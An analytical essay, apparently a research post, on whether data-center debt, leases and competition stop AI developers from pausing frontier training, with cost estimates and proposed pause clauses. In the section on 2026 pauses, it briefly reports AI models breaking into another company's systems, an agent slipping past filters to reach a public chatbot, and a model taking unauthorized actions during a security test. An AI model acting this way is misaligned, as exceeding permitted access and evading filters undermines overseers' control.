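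Congress could protect companies from liability when obeying a shutdown order makes them breach a contract. The Defense Production Act of 1950 protected companies from liability for acts that resulted from obeying government orders under it. An AI law could similarly excuse a company from a contractual duty to operate a data center, but it would need to cover rent explicitly, since an order to stop training doesn't prevent anyone from paying. Congress could also let developers delay their rent. The Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to the states, and even states can sometimes impair contracts in an emergency. In *Home Building & Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave struggling borrowers more time before they lost their property, as long as they paid a reasonable rent in the meantime.

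If Congress only let developers delay rent, the SPVs that lease to them could default on their own loans. To prevent that, the law would also have to delay the SPVs' loan payments or provide public money to cover them.

The nonprofits would have to overcome several obstacles before their case could affect any lease. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. A judge would also have to find that frontier development was unlawful, unfair or a nuisance, even though no law specifically bans it. Even then, landlords would argue that the developers had caused the order by breaking the law and so could not rely on force majeure.

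A final order against all five companies would probably lower the value of data centers and chips, because the most likely replacement tenants could no longer use them to develop frontier models. Abandoning a lease would then cost a developer more, and Meta's guarantee at Hyperion could cost Meta more. But the order would give the companies a defense against a separate lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny mentions, accusing four AI developers of illegally agreeing to slow down, because obeying a judge's order is not an agreement among competitors.

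If one of the five companies went bankrupt during the case, the automatic stay would probably halt the nonprofits' claim against it until the bankruptcy judge let the claim continue. The stay's police-power exception covers governments, not private groups.

The order could also prevent some of the takeovers that would defeat a developer's voluntary shutdown. Google could take over Anthropic's building at Lake Mariner, but it could not use the machines there for development the order forbade. Broadcom could still take over the TPUs and rent them to a company the nonprofits had not sued, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

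## Does debt prevent a safety pause?

Without a government order, a developer that pauses has to go on paying for its clusters. That suggests a simple argument that debt rules out safety pauses:

1. Frontier clusters come with large fixed payments.
2. A pause cuts the revenue that covers those payments.
3. A developer that misses payments loses control of the machines.
4. So a developer with financed clusters cannot pause, or will choose not to.

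EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year.

Some of these commitments are easier to end than others. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing about a deal in which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Ending it wouldn't help with a six-week pause, because Anthropic would still owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period, but it could help a great deal with a year-long pause.

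The claim about revenue is the weakest step in the argument. Developers earn money by running finished models for customers, and they can stop training a new model without switching off the old ones. Most of the pauses in 2026 stopped training but left existing models running.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an internal test in which several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted any use of frontier models in its research clusters where a model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed each job separately.

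For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. When it published its account on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Some of the cost will continue after the pause, because the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the model use it monitors.

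The second stop was broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, which suggests that the stop did not affect the products customers pay for.

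Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. Two incidents prompted the pause, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test.

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and that no incident had caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic's current models stayed available and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. Anthropic could instead use the chips meant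 for the delayed run to serve customers or run experiments.

No lender, landlord or joint-venture partner has been publicly reported as objecting to any of these pauses, but this is weak evidence that they would allow a pause. Loan negotiations are private, and a lender that is paid on time usually has no grounds to object, so the pauses don't show how lenders would respond to a missed payment. A loan amendment or waiver filed after a customer's pause would be much stronger evidence.

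The developers could also afford these pauses. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public when they paused in the summer, so they evidently thought they could explain a pause to investors. Anthropic had priced a share sale that could raise about $68.5 billion by the time it announced its November delay, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

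### The price of six idle weeks

Suppose investors had released the full $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs, and AI XPV Platform was repaying it in equal parts over five years. If the $6 billion senior class, whose rate is set just above Treasury yields, costs 5 percent, interest on the whole debt starts at about $2.06 billion a year. For six weeks, the platform would owe:

Principal: $34.5 billion ÷ 5 × 6/52 = $0.80 billion

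Interest: $2.06 billion × 6/52 = $0.24 billion

The total is roughly $1 billion, which Anthropic's rent would have to cover. The actual rent may be higher because the platform has its own costs. Anthropic also pays separately for the buildings, and a gigawatt of space would add about $280 million at the rent TeraWulf will charge in Kentucky.

EconoTimes puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue on October 31 at about $81 billion, or $222 million a day. A run rate scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year. The table compares this revenue with the payments on the TPU debt. For permanent retirement, it shows the debt outstanding on the day, excluding any early repayment fee.

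| Length of the stop | Owed to the TPU lenders | Days of revenue at October's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $1.0 billion | 5 |
| Six months | $4.4 billion | 20 |
| Permanent, halfway through the five years | $17.3 billion | 78 |
| Permanent, from the start | $34.5 billion | 155 |

Anthropic would owe the sums for the two pauses even if training continued, so the extra cost of pausing is delayed income. If the model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $930 million, nearly as much as the idle chips.

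Anthropic could also afford to retire this one fleet permanently. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, almost four times the whole TPU debt.

The comparison understates Anthropic's obligations, though, because the TPUs are only one of its commitments. Together these average more than $100 billion a year until 2030, while revenue is running at $81 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of only 11 percent for that quarter, so if revenue fell by more than 11 percent while costs stayed the same, Anthropic would make an adjusted operating loss.

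A loss isn't a missed payment. With no revenue at all, $131 billion would cover a little over a year of commitments at their average rate, leaving aside salaries and other expenses. A smaller developer could run out much sooner. The time it has is roughly:

Months = cash ÷ (fixed payments + other costs − continuing revenue), all per month

Suppose a developer has $600 million in cash and $200 million in monthly revenue, and spends $150 million a month on computing and $50 million on other costs. If it pauses only training, its revenue still covers its costs, and it can continue until it loses customers to rivals. Its cash would last six months if the pause halved its revenue, or three months if it had to withdraw its models altogether.

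The argument is mostly right once the cash runs out, because guarantors, lenders and landlords can then take the machines, though usually not immediately and not with the paused model's weights.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would cost far more than any decision in the table, because Anthropic would give up much of its future income and still owe whatever part of its $900.9 billion in commitments it could not cancel, resell or settle for less.

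### Debt or competition?

A developer that could afford a pause, even one with no debt, might still refuse because a rival would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a puzzle in game theory. Each AI company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing if the others slow down, so all of them continue.

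Amodei's explanations are about competition. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He opposes stopping AI development altogether partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he expects great benefits and thinks safe development is possible. He doesn't give debt as a reason, though a chief executive who had just sold shares might not want to mention it.

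The best-documented pauses of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Google and Meta can more easily pay for idle machines, using their advertising income. This is only weak evidence that debt isn't the main obstacle, because most of those pauses followed incidents at the company that paused, and a developer without an incident had less reason to stop.

Debt can increase competitive pressure. A developer whose commitments exceed its revenue needs its next model to sell, so it risks more from a late release than a rival that owes nothing. It may also need to borrow again soon. Epoch AI expects later chip loans to become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well, so a developer could worry that a long pause would make its next loan more expensive, even if it never missed a payment on the last one.

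Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as a sign that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model. So neither debt nor competition has ruled out a training pause of several weeks for a rich developer. Debt is a much more serious obstacle to a long stop that affects paying customers, and a developer with little cash might not survive one.

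### Terms that would leave room for a pause

A developer could reduce these risks by negotiating a permitted-pause clause before it signs. The clause would let it stop some or all of its work at a site for a limited time without breaching any duty to operate. In the cheapest version, the developer would keep paying rent. The landlord's or SPV's loan would need matching wording, because an excuse in a lease doesn't bind the lenders.

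The clause shouldn't require an incident. If it did, it wouldn't cover Anthropic's November delay, and a developer that found a danger early would have to wait for an accident before relying on it.

Relief from rent is harder to arrange, but lawyers could adapt the terms that Clifford Chance describes for power shortages. If the grid operator cuts a site's power, the tenant's rent falls in proportion to the cut, up to a cap, but the tenant gets no right to end the lease. The cap matters because many projects have little spare cash. Cash at Meta's Hyperion project can fall by only 10.7 percent before the project can't pay its lenders. Six weeks is 11.5 percent of a year, so six weeks of free rent would be slightly too much, but the project could manage six weeks at half rent.

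Alternatively, the tenant could keep paying full rent during a pause and get a credit later, once the lenders have been paid, as Clifford Chance suggests for power cuts. In the illustrative figures used earlier for Hyperion, the project has about $300 million a year left over after paying its lenders, and six weeks' rent is about $320 million. Meta would wait about 13 months to receive the full credit, and the owners would receive nothing in the meantime. This would protect the lenders completely, but it wouldn't help a developer that had no cash during the pause.

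That developer would need a payment reserve. Setting aside $1 billion for six weeks of TPU payments would cost about $20 million a year if the money earned two percentage points less than it cost to borrow. Existing reserves aren't designed for a pause. CoreWeave's SPV, for example, has to refill its reserve within 15 business days of using it, and that deadline could fall in the middle of a pause. A pause reserve should let the developer wait to refill it until after restarting.

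In a standstill, lenders promise not to demand early repayment or seize collateral for an agreed period. They might also agree to take the missed payments later, with interest. Deferring $1 billion for a year at 6 percent would cost $60 million. CoreWeave's lenders have already relaxed a loan's terms after signing, but a developer can't count on that in an emergency, particularly if postponing a payment needs every lender's consent.

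Everyone with a right to act would have to join the standstill. If only the chip lenders signed, the landlord could still end the building lease. The agreement should also postpone the due date rather than excuse a late payment, because a payment that isn't yet due can't trigger a guarantor's obligation to pay.

To allow for permanent retirement, the contract could fix in advance a price at which the developer could buy the racks and scrap them. At each date, the price would be the remaining debt plus a fee. With a 2 percent fee, buying out the TPU fleet halfway through its five years would cost about $17.6 billion. The owner might also want payment for its own stake. The developer would avoid an argument about what the chips were worth and wouldn't be destroying anyone else's property, but it would still have to deal with its building lease.

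### Paying to close coal plants early

Governments and utilities have faced a similar problem with coal-fired power plants, which often have years of debt or unrecovered investment left when someone wants to close them. One American solution is the ratepayer-backed bond. A state law lets the utility regulator add a charge to customers' electricity bills, and later regulators can't cancel it. A special-purpose company sells bonds that the charge will repay, and the utility uses the money to recover the rest of its investment in the plant.

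Investors accept a low interest rate because customers have to pay the charge for as long as they use the local grid. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, closed two coal units at its Karn plant in 2023 and raised $646 million this way. Customers keep paying for a closed plant, but usually less than if the utility had kept earning its normal return on it. If that return would have cost them 9 percent a year and the bonds cost 5 percent, they would save about $26 million in the first year.

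AI developers have no customers who are legally bound to pay for a closed data center. Copying the method would require another dependable source of money, such as a tax or a compulsory levy on all large users of computing. A voluntary fund would reassure lenders less, because companies could stop contributing when AI revenue fell, just when struggling developers would be most likely to ask for help.

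The Asian Development Bank tried a different method at Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt coal plant in West Java, Indonesia. Private investors own the plant and sell its electricity to the state utility under a contract that runs to July 2042. The bank proposed to refinance the plant on favorable terms so the owners would receive their returns sooner. In exchange, the plant would close in December 2035, more than six years early.

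The bank and the owners signed a memorandum in November 2022, and a year later they reached a non-binding framework agreement with the utility and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund. In December 2025 the Indonesian government dropped the plan. It said the plant was relatively modern and had many useful years left, and that the government would look for an older one.

A developer would face the same difficulty if it wanted to retire its newest cluster. That cluster might be the most dangerous to keep running, but it would also be the most valuable, and so the one owners and governments would least want to lose.

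Such slow negotiations would be an even bigger problem for AI, because three years is a small part of a coal plant's life but more than half of a five-year chip lease. If Anthropic spent three years negotiating the retirement of its TPUs, it would have repaid $20.7 billion of the $34.5 billion before anyone agreed to switch them off. A price schedule in the original contract would avoid most of that delay.

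Buying out chips, like buying out coal plants, also has the weakness that someone may build a replacement if demand remains. A government can refuse to license another coal plant, but a chip supplier could sell its next batch to a different developer within months.

### Lenders' objections

Lenders would probably charge for any clause that made their income less certain. Clifford Chance compares the bonds for two data centers that came to market about six weeks apart. At River Bend in Louisiana, one of the five sites in Anthropic's expansion, the tenant has no credit rating, and a large technology company guarantees its rent. At Beacon Point in Texas, the tenant is a large technology company, and the bonds pay about 0.2 percentage points less interest than River Bend's.

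On $34.5 billion of debt, 0.2 percentage points comes to $69 million a year. That gives some idea of how much more investors might charge for a weaker lease. But a pause clause would weaken a lease in a different way, and Clifford Chance cautions that the two deals also differed in timing and in their protection against construction problems.

A pause clause could do more damage by lowering a bond's credit rating than by slightly raising its interest rate. S&P and Fitch rate the River Bend bonds BBB minus, the lowest investment-grade rating. If a pause clause had lowered their rating by one step, they would have been junk bonds, which many insurers and funds can buy only in small amounts. Rating agencies also disagree about lease terms, so one might ignore a clause that another would penalize.

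These objections are strong against a rent-free pause but weak if the developer keeps paying. They are also easier to address in a new contract. Clifford Chance writes that before signing, a landlord can shape a lease to suit a target rating at no extra cost, but changing the financing to fit a signed lease is much harder. Developers that already have long leases would need to persuade landlords and lenders who have no obligation to negotiate.

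The hardest objection to answer is that a developer running out of money could falsely announce that its model was dangerous to claim a rent holiday. Its lenders would struggle to judge whether the danger was real, and by the time they found out, the developer might have spent its remaining cash on something else.

A contract could let the developer pause at once and give an outside evaluator two weeks to confirm that the safety reason was genuine. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, to review the summer's incidents. The contract could also require the developer to stop the same work on all of its clusters, so that it couldn't use a safety claim to escape one expensive lease and carry on elsewhere. Charging interest on deferred rent would further discourage false claims.

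Lenders might also insist that a developer already behind on its payments can't use the clause. That would prevent much of the abuse, but it would also exclude a developer that discovered a real danger while short of cash. A payment reserve would cover that case better, provided the developer had funded it before running short and lenders couldn't take the reserve for earlier debts.
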